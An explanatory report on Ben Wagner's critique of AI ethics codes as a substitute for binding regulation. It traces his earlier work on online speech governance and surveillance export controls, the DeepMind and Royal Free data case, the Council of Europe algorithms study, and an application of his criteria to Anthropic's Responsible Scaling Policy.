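# Ben Wagner's critique of AI ethics as an escape from regulation

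## Ben Wagner's early work on online speech and surveillance exports

Ben Wagner is a scholar of technology policy and human rights who argued in a short 2018 essay that voluntary ethics for artificial intelligence (AI) was becoming a substitute for binding rules. By then, companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing AI principles, usually about themes such as fairness and transparency, but few of these gave anyone a legal claim. In the preceding years, Wagner had studied who decides what people may say on the internet and how governments should control the sale of surveillance equipment to repressive states. Some, but not all, of the essay's concerns already appear in that earlier work.

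Wagner received his doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in December 2013 for a thesis on freedom of expression online. According to ITU's *Ben Wagner* (2018), a speaker biography from the UN telecommunications agency, he founded the Centre for Internet and Human Rights at European University Viadrina in Germany in 2014 and directed it until 2016; by April 2018 he was an assistant professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, where he ran a laboratory on privacy and sustainable computing. TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, now lists him as associate professor of human rights and technology and director of its AI Futures Lab. He has also been a professor at Inholland, a Dutch university of applied sciences, since September 2021, and at IT:U, a new university in Linz, since 2025. IT:U's *Ben Wagner* page gives his title there as University Professor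 of Human Rights and Technology. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where he was once a researcher, describes him as an expert adviser to the European Parliament, the European Commission and the Council of Europe, among others.

### Ethics codes, self-regulation, binding regulation and human rights

Wagner's argument depends on distinguishing four things that people often confuse. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a woman's loan application because of where she was born. Her options depend on the kind of rule she can invoke.

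An AI ethics code is a published set of principles for building or using AI that has no legal force. If the bank has one, she can cite its fairness principle to the bank or take the story to a newspaper, but nobody has to answer her. Self-regulation means rules that companies or industries set for themselves and may change or drop. If the banks' trade association runs a complaints office, she can complain there and the office may tell the bank to reconsider, but the association can end the scheme whenever it chooses.

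Binding regulation consists of rules that public authorities make and can enforce, and that give injured people a legal remedy. Under the EU's data protection law she can complain to a supervisory authority, which has the power to fine the bank, and she can sue for compensation. Human rights are rights that treaties or constitutions guarantee, and they chiefly bind states. If her country's courts leave her without protection against discrimination, she can bring a complaint against the state itself at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. ("Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for the rights in its own Charter.)

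A social network's terms of service look like self-regulation because the company writes them and can change them, but they are also a contract with the user. Much of Wagner's first book concerns such rules.

### Who sets the limits of speech online

In *Global Free Expression* (2016), Wagner argues that the internet has acquired a "global default" of permissible speech, a set of limits that apply more or less everywhere and that no single actor controls. He studies companies and liberal democracies in Europe and North America, and asks how such limits could arise with almost no institutions to set them.

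Wagner (2016) describes several mechanisms that regulate online speech. One is the community of practice, a group of people who do similar work and share norms, such as the staff who handle abuse reports at internet companies. Wagner argues that these groups regulate speech according to their own norms. Another is governance through architecture, in which a system's design determines what users can do. For example, a filter can block certain uploads for all users without any prosecution. A third is network gatekeeping, the power of whoever controls a point through which information must pass.

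Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while the US constitution generally protects it as speech. A company with users in both countries cannot meet the demands it faces by applying one country's law everywhere. In *The Private Sector and Content Regulation*, Wagner (2016) examines how AOL, Google and Facebook handled this problem and argues that conflicting laws and outside pressure lead internet companies to create their own norms. He had compared Facebook's content rules with those of the United States in an earlier article, *Governing Internet Expression*.

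Wagner makes his strongest claim later in the book, in the chapter *Governing Internet Expression* (2016), which shares its title with his thesis and article. He concedes that parts of the regime draw on public regulation and legislation but holds that "the vast majority" of it rests on private norms and practices. Private companies define, manage and carry out the rules under agreements with one another. They also prefer to regulate technical systems rather than individual people, which helps the same limits spread across borders.

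On this account, a Facebook user who wants to know what she may post should look first at Facebook's rules. National law still matters, because conflicting national laws are part of what drives the companies to write rules. "The vast majority" is a claim about proportion across the whole regime. Wagner chose his companies because they were crucial to the development of private content regulation, so they are good cases for explaining how private rules come about but much weaker ones for estimating what share of all decisions on speech those rules govern.

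In his thesis, *Governing internet expression*, Wagner (2013) calls the arrangement "legitimacy theatre", a form of governance that keeps institutions weak and the state's involvement small while private actors coordinate extensively behind it.

### Export controls on surveillance technology

Export controls require companies to notify their government or obtain a licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Officials examine the product and the buyer, and can refuse a licence on set grounds. Refusals are rare. Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014), in *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance*, report that the US Department of Commerce processed 24,782 applications in the 2013 financial year and denied 177.

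Surveillance equipment entered this system after protests in Iran in 2009 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. In *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade?*, a chapter that largely dates from 2018, Wagner and Horth (2025) recall that Nokia Siemens had exported a monitoring system to Iran. They add that it had also exported surveillance systems to Bahrain, where the authorities used them in arresting and torturing political opponents. The Wall Street Journal put the retail market for surveillance tools at about $5 billion a year in 2011, up from almost nothing a decade earlier.

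Wagner wrote a paper on surveillance exports for the Dutch development organisation Hivos in January 2012. Later that year, the European Parliament (2012) published his longer report, Wagner (2012), in *After the Arab Spring*. The report covers Tunisia, Egypt, Syria, Libya and Bahrain before and during the uprisings and makes short-, medium- and long-term recommendations for European foreign policy. At the time, the EU was restricting surveillance exports country by country, banning those to Syria in January 2012 and to Iran in March. In December, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published a complaint that the EU still lacked general rules.

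The case for including human rights among the licensing criteria is clearest in the 2014 report. Adding a product to a control list only means that an official will review the sale, and the official still needs a ground for refusing it. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that then had 41 states, whose stated purpose is to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of arms. Spyware used by a secret police force may endanger dissidents at home without destabilising any neighbouring country. Maurer and colleagues therefore wanted states to commit to human rights criteria as well as a longer list.

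The EU's rules on arms exports offered a model. They require governments to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that military equipment "might" be used for internal repression, and the report stresses that "might" demands less evidence than "will". German practice on dual-use goods was much weaker. Officials had to show that a concrete harm was likely, most surveillance products needed no licence unless they contained encryption, and an exporter who broke the rules on regulated surveillance goods risked only a fine of up to €500,000. EU law let governments stop exports of unlisted goods on human rights grounds, and Italy used that power in 2012 to block an export to Syria's state telecommunications body, but Maurer and colleagues found no German provision for using it.

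### The Wassenaar changes and the objection from security researchers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added two kinds of surveillance product to their control list. The first, proposed by France, covers systems that analyse, extract and index traffic on a national-scale network and can search it for particular people. A product is covered only if it meets all of these conditions, and Maurer and colleagues feared that this would leave out some of the most worrying systems. The second, proposed by Britain, concerns "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences in order to take or alter data or to make the device run instructions supplied from outside. The drafters controlled the equipment and software for producing, delivering and operating intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled because otherwise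 a victim who crossed a border with an infected laptop might break the law.

The last item, the technology for development, caused the trouble. Researchers who discover a security flaw often write code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then send the code to colleagues or a manufacturer abroad. The same knowledge goes into spyware. When the US Department of Commerce consulted the public on its version of the controls, security experts protested that the wording would cover ordinary defensive work. The digital rights group Access Now also warned of an unintended chilling effect.

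The critics had a good historical argument. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, so manufacturers built deliberately weak "export-grade" versions. Some were still in use decades later, when attackers could break them easily.

Wagner and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. In part of their 2014 report, they discussed how to avoid a repeat of the encryption disputes, pointed out that Wassenaar's rules generally exempt software in the public domain, and urged security researchers to help draft the controls. They also wanted governments to loosen the remaining limits on encryption, because people need it to protect themselves against surveillance. They described the new language as "very narrow" and not intended to affect research into vulnerabilities. But the Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes an official letter saying that the United States had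 proposed dropping the controls on development technology altogether, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar states narrowed the control considerably. Wagner and Horth partly blame the American draft, which went well beyond the Wassenaar text, but concede that some of the criticism concerned the Wassenaar text itself.

### Human rights in EU licensing

Wassenaar lists are not legally binding, but the EU makes them binding on its member states, and the 2013 additions took effect there at the end of 2014. In 2016 the European Commission proposed adding a separate EU list of surveillance technologies and a power to stop exports of unlisted goods where there was evidence that the buyer might use them for serious human rights violations. In 2014 the Commission had considered basing its policy on "human security", a concept that puts the safety of individuals at the centre of security policy. Civil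 society groups and member states objected, and the 2016 proposal did not use the term. Wagner and Horth welcome its removal because they think such a vague concept can justify almost anything.

The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal in November 2020, and the EU adopted the new regulation in 2021. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product if the national authority has warned that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who discovers that a buyer intends such a use must tell the authority. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU*, from the Council of the EU, cites *After the Arab Spring*. This is some evidence that officials' advisers knew the report, but not that it shaped the law.

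Wagner doubted that better criteria would be enough. In *Whose Politics?*, Wagner (2021) writes that licensing agencies told him "time and time again" that they did not consider themselves competent to judge human rights conditions abroad and lacked the resources to learn. Exporters saw the procedure as a nuisance. So a company that wants to make a sale describes the human rights situation in the buyer's country, an official without the relevant expertise reads the description under time pressure, and the public sees neither the claim nor the decision. Wagner names no agency and gives no count of these remarks, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how widespread it is.

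He proposed that governments publish licence applications with only small redactions, so that local groups could correct false accounts of their own country. He also proposed that human rights bodies audit a sample of decisions. To counter "export control havens", countries that attract surveillance companies by leaving exports unregulated, he suggested that the EU could blacklist them, as governments do with tax havens, and offer easier trade to countries with adequate controls.

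### Links with the work on AI

Wagner is suspicious of display throughout this work. He wrote of "legitimacy theatre" in 2013, and in 2021 of exporters "performing" human rights for licensing officials. Ethics-washing, which means displaying ethical commitment to look responsible and avoid binding rules, is a similar idea. Wagner and Horth also discuss scholars who dismiss "ethical" foreign policy as empty talk when the same governments keep selling arms to abusive regimes, but Wagner and Horth think it is too simple to dismiss export controls for that reason.

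Export control havens also resemble ethics-shopping, the practice of choosing whichever ethical framework or jurisdiction suits the chooser. But the article on havens appeared three years after the AI essay, so it cannot be the source of the idea. In both fields, Wagner wants outside participation and independent oversight.

The work on speech offers less support. Wagner describes companies that exercise private power by writing their own rules, but they do so because national laws conflict. In 2018 he attributed a different motive to AI ethics, that of keeping new laws away.

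The export papers also do not simply prefer binding rules to voluntary ones. Wagner and Horth call the non-binding Wassenaar Arrangement "remarkably successful" at spreading its norms for such a weak institution, and note that China enforces most of its restrictions without being a member. They also describe China's monitoring and punishment of violations as poor, so the arrangement may have been better at getting its lists copied than at getting them enforced. But Wassenaar is voluntary only for governments. Once a government has written the list into national law, an exporter who ignores it can be fined, and in the United States sent to prison for up to 20 years. A company that ignores its own AI ethics code runs no comparable risk unless another law applies.

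## The 2018 essay on DeepMind and the EU's AI ethics guidelines

Wagner (2018) begins *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, a five-page essay he calls a "provocation", by saying that technology policymakers agree that "something must be done" but find it hard to say what. He argues that those who cannot or will not regulate then turn to ethics as the "soft" option, using it to give structure to companies' existing self-regulation. He writes that ethics has become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

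An ethics code normally sets higher standards than the law. Wagner worries that a framework for going beyond the law also lets people ignore it, because a company that talks about its higher standards can draw attention away from whether it meets the legal minimum. He connects this with a wider resistance to regulation and takes his examples from internet governance. The UN's Internet Governance Forum can discuss rules but has no means of implementing them. A group of Microsoft authors proposed an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, with only a small role for states, and researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed excluding states altogether. These last two examples support his argument less than he suggests, because states are often the suspects in cyberattacks. That is a good reason to keep them off the investigating body, and it has little to do with escaping regulation.

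### DeepMind and the Royal Free records

Wagner's main evidence about companies is something he heard on a conference panel. DataEthics.eu's *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* quotes a version of the essay that places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018. According to Wagner, a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He does not name her or quote her directly.

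The data came from the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that manages a London hospital. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* recounts that the trust signed an agreement in September 2015 under which DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The trust supplied them for safety tests of Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

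In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. It found that the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, according to the announcement carried in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) that the trust breached at least four data protection principles. The regulator asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices. It imposed no fine, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, and Streams could go on using the data.

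The ruling was against the trust and not DeepMind because the 1998 Act then in force placed the legal duties on "controllers", which decide why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that a separate independent review cleared DeepMind of breaking the law on the ground that it was only a processor.

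So the panellist was wrong to blame the government, since an NHS trust is a public body but not a ministry. She was right that the regulator had held somebody other than DeepMind responsible, which Wagner does not mention. His anecdote still supports the narrower criticism that a company claiming to hold itself to a higher standard than the law could have asked whether the patients knew, whoever had the legal duty. But DeepMind did not use ethics to escape a law, because the regulator had already applied the law before the remarks about ethics were made.

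### The Commission's plan and "potential fundamental rights"

Wagner's example from government is a short 2018 statement in which the European Commission announced that it would develop AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights", after a large consultation. The guidelines would also build on a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission. The plan existed at least a few weeks before the announcement, since TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions it on 12 March.

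The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not "simply call for the implementation of fundamental rights" in digital technologies. One answer, which he does not discuss, is that the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. It usually does not bind a software company until a legislature turns a Charter right into a duty for companies. This explains why the Commission needed a further instrument, but not why it chose guidelines over legislation.

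Wagner objects that the guidelines turn rights into "potential fundamental rights". Like any ethics code, the guidelines would give an injured person no legal claim. Existing laws would still protect her, but Wagner fears that policymakers will come to treat the rights themselves as unenforceable ethical aspirations.

He also objects to the choice of principles. By his account, the European Group on Ethics included some matters related to fundamental rights, such as human dignity, but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. It also added sustainability, which he calls "completely unrelated". He is mistaken about sustainability, because Article 37 of the Charter, on environmental protection, refers to sustainable development. The omissions support his point better, since readers of a legal catalogue of rights cannot pick the ones they prefer.

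The Commission threatened stricter regulation if necessary but did not specify what would trigger it or what the law would contain. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for this arrangement, in which private actors regulate themselves because the state might otherwise step in. Wagner reasons that the Commission would act only once companies had violated the principles often and publicly, so anyone who wanted the principles to become law would have a reason to violate them. He concludes that AI ethics becomes a "quasi-binding instrument" that turns into law only "if it is sufficiently violated".

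This is an inference from a vague threat, since the Commission never set a quota of violations. The same threat could also make companies behave well to avoid legislation. People would then have some protection while the threat lasted, though still no legal remedy. This objection doesn't undermine Wagner's practical demand that a government threatening to legislate specify when it will do so and what the law would require. The EU eventually passed a law, the AI Act, in 2024.

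The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies calls for a common "ethical and legal framework" and offers principles that "could also guide reflection on binding law". The ethicists did not present ethics as an alternative to law either.

### The origin of "ethics-washing" and "ethics-shopping"

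Wagner uses "ethics-washing" without defining it. In a note, he credits the word to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Marsden may not have been the first to use it.

Wagner takes the term "ethics shopping" from the European Group on Ethics but changes its meaning. The Group was worried that some countries were passing laws on robots and AI while others had done nothing. In the passage that NGI's *Towards a shared Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, it warned that "regulatory patchworks" could lead to AI development moving to regions with lower ethical standards, so the shopping it had in mind was among places. It blamed a lack of coordination among countries and wanted a common framework to fix it. Wagner instead presents the warning as an admission about the Commission's own approach.

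Elsewhere in the essay, Wagner is more concerned with the large number of ethical frameworks. This is closer to the definition of ethics shopping that the philosopher Luciano Floridi gave in 2019, which covers choosing or revising ethical principles to fit what one already does. A company can do this without relocating, and a common European law would not stop it.

### Six criteria for a thick approach

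Wagner does not reject ethics. He writes that his criticism does not do justice to the many people who "think long and hard" about ethical frameworks, and that law and ethics can both improve behaviour. In his view they should meet in the design of technology, for example in "privacy by design", where engineers build data protection into a system from the start. The difficulty is to tell serious frameworks from the rest. He calls the serious ones "thick" and the others "thin", and he applies the same test to frameworks based on human rights. To count as thick, a framework must at minimum:

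1. engage early and regularly with all relevant stakeholders outside the organisation;
2. provide a mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public;
3. make decisions transparently, so that outsiders can see the reasons for them;
4. set out a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards and plausibly justify choosing these values and rights over others;
5. ensure that ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights;
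6. explain how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner writes that neither DeepMind nor the Commission had met many of these challenges, but he does not go through the list for either. The Commission had not yet written its guidelines, and the consultation it planned would have counted towards the first criterion. DeepMind's health division had a review committee with some real independence. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020), which draws on an interview with the committee's chair, Julian Huppert, reports that its members had signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire their own researchers. This largely meets the second criterion. The committee no longer existed by the end of 2018, after Google absorbed the division.

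The list also omits any requirement for a legal remedy. Wagner's chief complaint about the EU's plan is that it leaves people without one, yet a framework could meet all six of his criteria and still give an injured person nothing to enforce.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that technology companies use ethics as a façade but argues that their critics have begun to trivialise ethics in response. She calls this "ethics bashing". These critics equate moral philosophy with ethics boards and self-regulation, see it as a rival to political action, or dismiss it as ivory-tower talk. Bietti defends moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that helps people judge any policy, including a proposed law.

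Wagner mostly escapes this charge because he explicitly defends rigorous ethics. But his criteria cover procedure far more than substance. Taylor and Dencik's account of Palantir, an American data analytics company, shows the difference. They find the company's published principles credible, including privacy by design and human involvement in decisions. Yet none of these principles settles whether Palantir should supply a customer that uses its software to do harm. Moral philosophy addresses that question directly, while Wagner's criteria address it only through the demand to justify one's values.

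### The criteria applied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" from AI. The table compares Wagner's criteria with the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy did not exist when Wagner wrote his essay, and the judgements in the table are this report's.

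| Criterion | What Anthropic's text provides | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. External participation | Anthropic "will usually" seek comments on its risk reports from trusted outside experts. Its executives propose changes to the policy and its board approves them. | Weak: no role for the wider public |
| 2. Independent oversight | Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. A third party checks compliance with procedures about once a year. | Met, but reviewers cannot stop a release |
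| 3. Transparent decisions | Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, with its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. It must disclose redactions. | Met, apart from what it redacts |
| 4. Stable standards | The policy links levels of AI capability to safeguards and explains the choice. Anthropic calls it "a living document" and issued five versions between February and July 2026. | Reasoned but unstable |
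| 5. No substitute for rights | The policy covers catastrophic risks, makes no commitment on human rights and favours outside governance of all leading developers. | Does not replace rights or address them |
| 6. Relation to law | Anthropic will handle legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy in separate documents. It gives no general rule for conflicts. | Partly met |

Wagner treats the six criteria as a minimum, so the policy counts as thin, mainly because of the first and fourth.

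The instability matters because it affected the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version included a promise to pause if those measures were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company now distinguishes what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

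The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The change therefore broke no rule, but it shows why Wagner distrusts self-regulation, since the company that made the promise could withdraw it when keeping it became burdensome.

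There is some evidence on smaller commitments, but it comes from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) lists several occasions in the policy's first year when it fell short of the text. It finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but an outsider can't tell from the company's own list whether it is complete.

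External review has produced at least one public disagreement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.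 Under the policy, meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the models concerned, but does not by itself require Anthropic to stop.

### Whether ethics codes delay laws

Wagner's larger claim is that talk of ethics takes the place of regulation. He supports this causal claim with one anecdote about a company and one policy statement, but he does not measure whether ethics codes delay laws. That would require estimating when a legislature would have acted without a code, perhaps by comparing similar industries or countries.

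Taylor and Dencik come closer to the motives. They drew on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019, including interviews at phone network operators and data consultancies and observation of AI ethics events. For this paper they added interviews in Europe with campaigners, an ethicist, company staff who ran ethics programmes and an outside member of a corporate ethics committee. They report the number of these added interviews inconsistently, as eight or nine.

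They found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. Some people in the field see ethical discussion as a way to keep the digital economy running without interruption from the law. Others use it to limit damage to a company's reputation, to insure against public panic or as a form of corporate social responsibility. Courtney Bowman, who co-directs Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team, told them that the ethics process helped the company recruit graduates who would otherwise refuse to work there. Avoiding regulation is thus one of several motives, and a company can have more than one.

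Taylor and Dencik also observe that companies tend to publish guidelines when their reputation is suffering and regulation is possible. This timing fits Wagner's theory, but it would also fit a company that had taken its critics seriously.

The most direct testimony comes from people outside the companies. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, told Taylor and Dencik that much of the debate was "really about how do we avoid regulation". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the Commission's expert group on AI, told the European Parliament in 2019 that industry cultivates ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid or deter" regulation. He also said that industry members insisted on removing the words "red lines" from the group's document. Metzinger took part in those discussions, so he is a good witness to what people demanded, but he is inferring why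 they demanded it. Neither he nor Ruiz shows that the ethics debates delayed any law.

Taylor and Dencik cite Wagner for the DeepMind example, so their paper is not independent support for it either. They write that DeepMind processed patients' data on the basis of its claim to be an ethical company, but in Wagner's version the employee made that claim in 2018, more than two years after the agreement with the hospital.

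Some evidence suggests that ethics initiatives and voluntary measures can lead to regulation. Germany's government set up a data ethics commission to suggest legislation. Its chair, Christiane Woopen, who also chaired the European Group on Ethics, asked in 2019 what alternative there was to ethics as a basis for regulation. More recently, GovAI reports that companies' voluntary safety frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes further legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development, and presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards it (Amodei, 2026).

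A company that publicly calls for legislation may still oppose a bill that threatens its business. But if voluntary frameworks did become models for binding rules, they did not simply replace regulation, as Wagner feared they would. They may still have influenced what the laws cover. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic risks, so a law modelled closely on it would not help someone whose bank's software had wrongly refused her a loan.

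## Human rights law as the alternative, and what Europe did next

Wagner's preferred alternative to weak ethics codes is human rights law. Before writing the essay, he spent two years as rapporteur for a Council of Europe study on what human rights require of software. A rapporteur drafts a text that a committee then discusses and changes. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states (47 at the time). Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court in Strasbourg enforces.

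### The Council of Europe study

The governments of the Council of Europe's member states ordered *Algorithms and Human Rights*, a study published in March 2018. They wanted to know how automated data processing, "in particular algorithms", affects human rights and what this might mean for regulation. A committee of thirteen experts on internet companies chose Wagner as rapporteur at its first meeting, in March 2016. Five of the thirteen worked for ministries or public agencies, including a German and a Russian ministry. TU Delft's catalogue credits the study to Wagner, Schulz and colleagues (2018) and lists all thirteen members as authors, so its wording is the committee's and not Wagner's alone.

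The committee examined the rights to a fair trial, privacy, free expression, assembly and association, an effective remedy, non-discrimination, social and public services, and free elections. It warned, for example, that a tool for deciding which defendants get bail can carry racial bias from old data into new decisions and that the filters of the time could not recognise irony.

Its nine conclusions are advice that no state has to follow, and most are for public authorities. The committee said these authorities should assess the human rights impact of algorithmic decision-making before using it anywhere in public administration, and should answer for the resulting decisions. It also wanted ways for injured people to obtain redress, certification and audits to check that systems respect human rights, and sector-specific standards for businesses such as banks and insurers. It said states should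 not impose a general duty on internet platforms to monitor content automatically, because this intrudes on privacy and discourages people from speaking.

### The right to an effective remedy

If someone has an arguable claim that a state has failed to respect one of their other Convention rights, Article 13 of the Convention entitles them to an effective remedy before a national authority. The remedy must work in practice as well as in law. A complaints body or a national human rights institution may be able to help, so the person need not start in court.

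Suppose the woman whose bank's software refused her a loan has such a claim. The committee describes several obstacles she would face. She may not know that software prepared the decision, or that it used her data. If she finds out, she may not know whether to blame the programmers, the firm that sold the system or the bank. She also needs a reason for the refusal, because she cannot dispute a decision that nobody explains. The committee therefore reads Article 13 as implying a right to "a reasoned and individual decision".

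The committee would let software handle the first stage of a complaint. After that, the person complaining must be able to ask for a review at a higher level within the organisation and, if this fails, go to court.

Large platforms had already automated much of their complaint handling. Many users often had to report the same item before the software passed it to a human, who worked under time pressure with few instructions. When YouTube removed a video of a European Parliament debate on torture, the Dutch member Marietje Schaake complained. Google restored it within hours and apologised publicly. The committee doubted that every complaint received such attention.

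Even if the loan applicant goes to court, she may not learn the reason for the decision. The committee cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit agency keep its scoring formula as a business secret and made it disclose only the data that went in. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied newer data protection law and ruled more favourably for a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

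### A "tactical move" and "regulatory restraint"

In its chapter on regulation, the committee remarks on how often people use the word "ethics" when discussing algorithms. It suggests, without naming anyone, that this could be a "tactical move" by people hoping to escape strict rules, an accusation Wagner makes more forcefully. The committee adds that the interest in ethics may also reflect a need to think harder about how different kinds of norms fit together.

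Yet five pages earlier the committee says that "regulatory restraint" is warranted for now, because regulators may not know enough to write good standards and regulation can itself harm human rights. It therefore suggests starting with more transparency and accountability rather than direct regulation. In the essay, by contrast, Wagner treats the lack of legislation as the urgent problem.

The committee's two positions are easier to reconcile if "direct regulation" means governments prescribing how software works. The committee's example is the gambling machine standard in Australia and New Zealand, which limits the standard deviation of a game and names the algorithm for verifying the software. The committee doubted that this method would suit the many other fields that use algorithms. A law that makes a bank give reasons for refusing a loan does not prescribe how the bank's software works.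 The committee also says that devising accountability mechanisms is the task of states and should not be left to private actors alone.

But the committee wanted industry to develop standards, with governments "able to step in" when these fail. It did not define what would count as failure. Wagner soon criticised the European Commission for much the same arrangement.

### How the drafts changed

The drafts do not suggest that cautious officials toned down Wagner's views. In *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms*, Wagner (2016) warns readers not to use the report to justify regulating the development of algorithms, because this would gravely infringe freedom of expression, thought and research. But he calls the claim that regulating algorithms is impossible "evidently false", and he recommends redress for consumers and full transparency for automated systems in government.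 He also presents professional ethics for engineers as one possible way to influence how they write software, and shows no suspicion of ethics in the draft.

The second draft of *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (Wagner, 2017) dates from February 2017. It still contains neither the phrase "tactical move" nor "regulatory restraint". Its advice that governments approach direct regulation of algorithms with "extreme care" is a stronger warning than the committee's final wording.

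The Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017) records that the committee decided in March to set policy objectives rather than write normative provisions. Wagner submitted new versions of the chapters on regulation and conclusions at the end of August, and the members agreed on further changes in September. Both phrases appear in the text attached to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017), dated 6 October, so they were added between February and October 2017. Wagner or another member could have written them.

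The section on remedies became firmer over the same period. In February 2017 it said states should "encourage" companies to respect human rights and set up complaint mechanisms. The published study says states must ensure that they do.

### The case for rights over ethics codes

Unlike an ethics code, a human rights treaty lists rights that governments have negotiated and companies cannot change. Courts have spent decades interpreting these rights, and a person who has been harmed can ask a court to apply them. The committee adds that a human rights framework covers more than transparency and accountability, because people using it must consider all the rights that a system may affect.

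The list is less settled than this suggests. The committee itself thought states might have to extend or reinterpret human rights to protect people's autonomy against algorithms. It also left some questions to ethics, such as whom a driverless car should endanger when it cannot avoid an accident. But a court has to publish its reasons when it reinterprets a right, unlike a company revising its own ethics code.

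A common objection is that human rights treaties bind states and not companies, so the loan applicant cannot sue her bank in Strasbourg. But states also have a duty to protect people from private actors. The committee's section on remedies cites *O'Keeffe v Ireland*, in which the Strasbourg court held Ireland responsible for failing to protect a girl from sexual abuse by a teacher at a state-funded school under church management. A state that left people unprotected against discriminatory software might face a similar claim. This route is indirect, because the judgment is against the state and the company need not change anything until the state acts.

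*O'Keeffe* also shows how slow the courts can be. The abuse took place in 1973, Louise O'Keeffe sued in 1998 and the Strasbourg court ruled in 2014. The committee said Google was changing its search algorithm hundreds of times a year, so a judgment could easily concern a version that no longer exists. Regulators can act faster than courts, but the committee complained that governments were unwilling to fund data protection authorities properly. Most companies still obey most laws without waiting for a judgment, because somebody could enforce them, but this deterrent fails where companies know that the regulator has no staff.

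Rights also conflict. Removing a hateful post protects its targets but restricts its author's speech. Under the Convention, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. Judges applying this test still disagree. In *Perinçek v Switzerland*, one of several cases that the committee cites for their divided votes, the Strasbourg judges split ten to seven over the conviction of a politician who had denied the Armenian genocide. Ethics codes contain the same conflicts, but nobody has the authority to settle them for everyone, so the law has the advantage here even when its answer is contestable.

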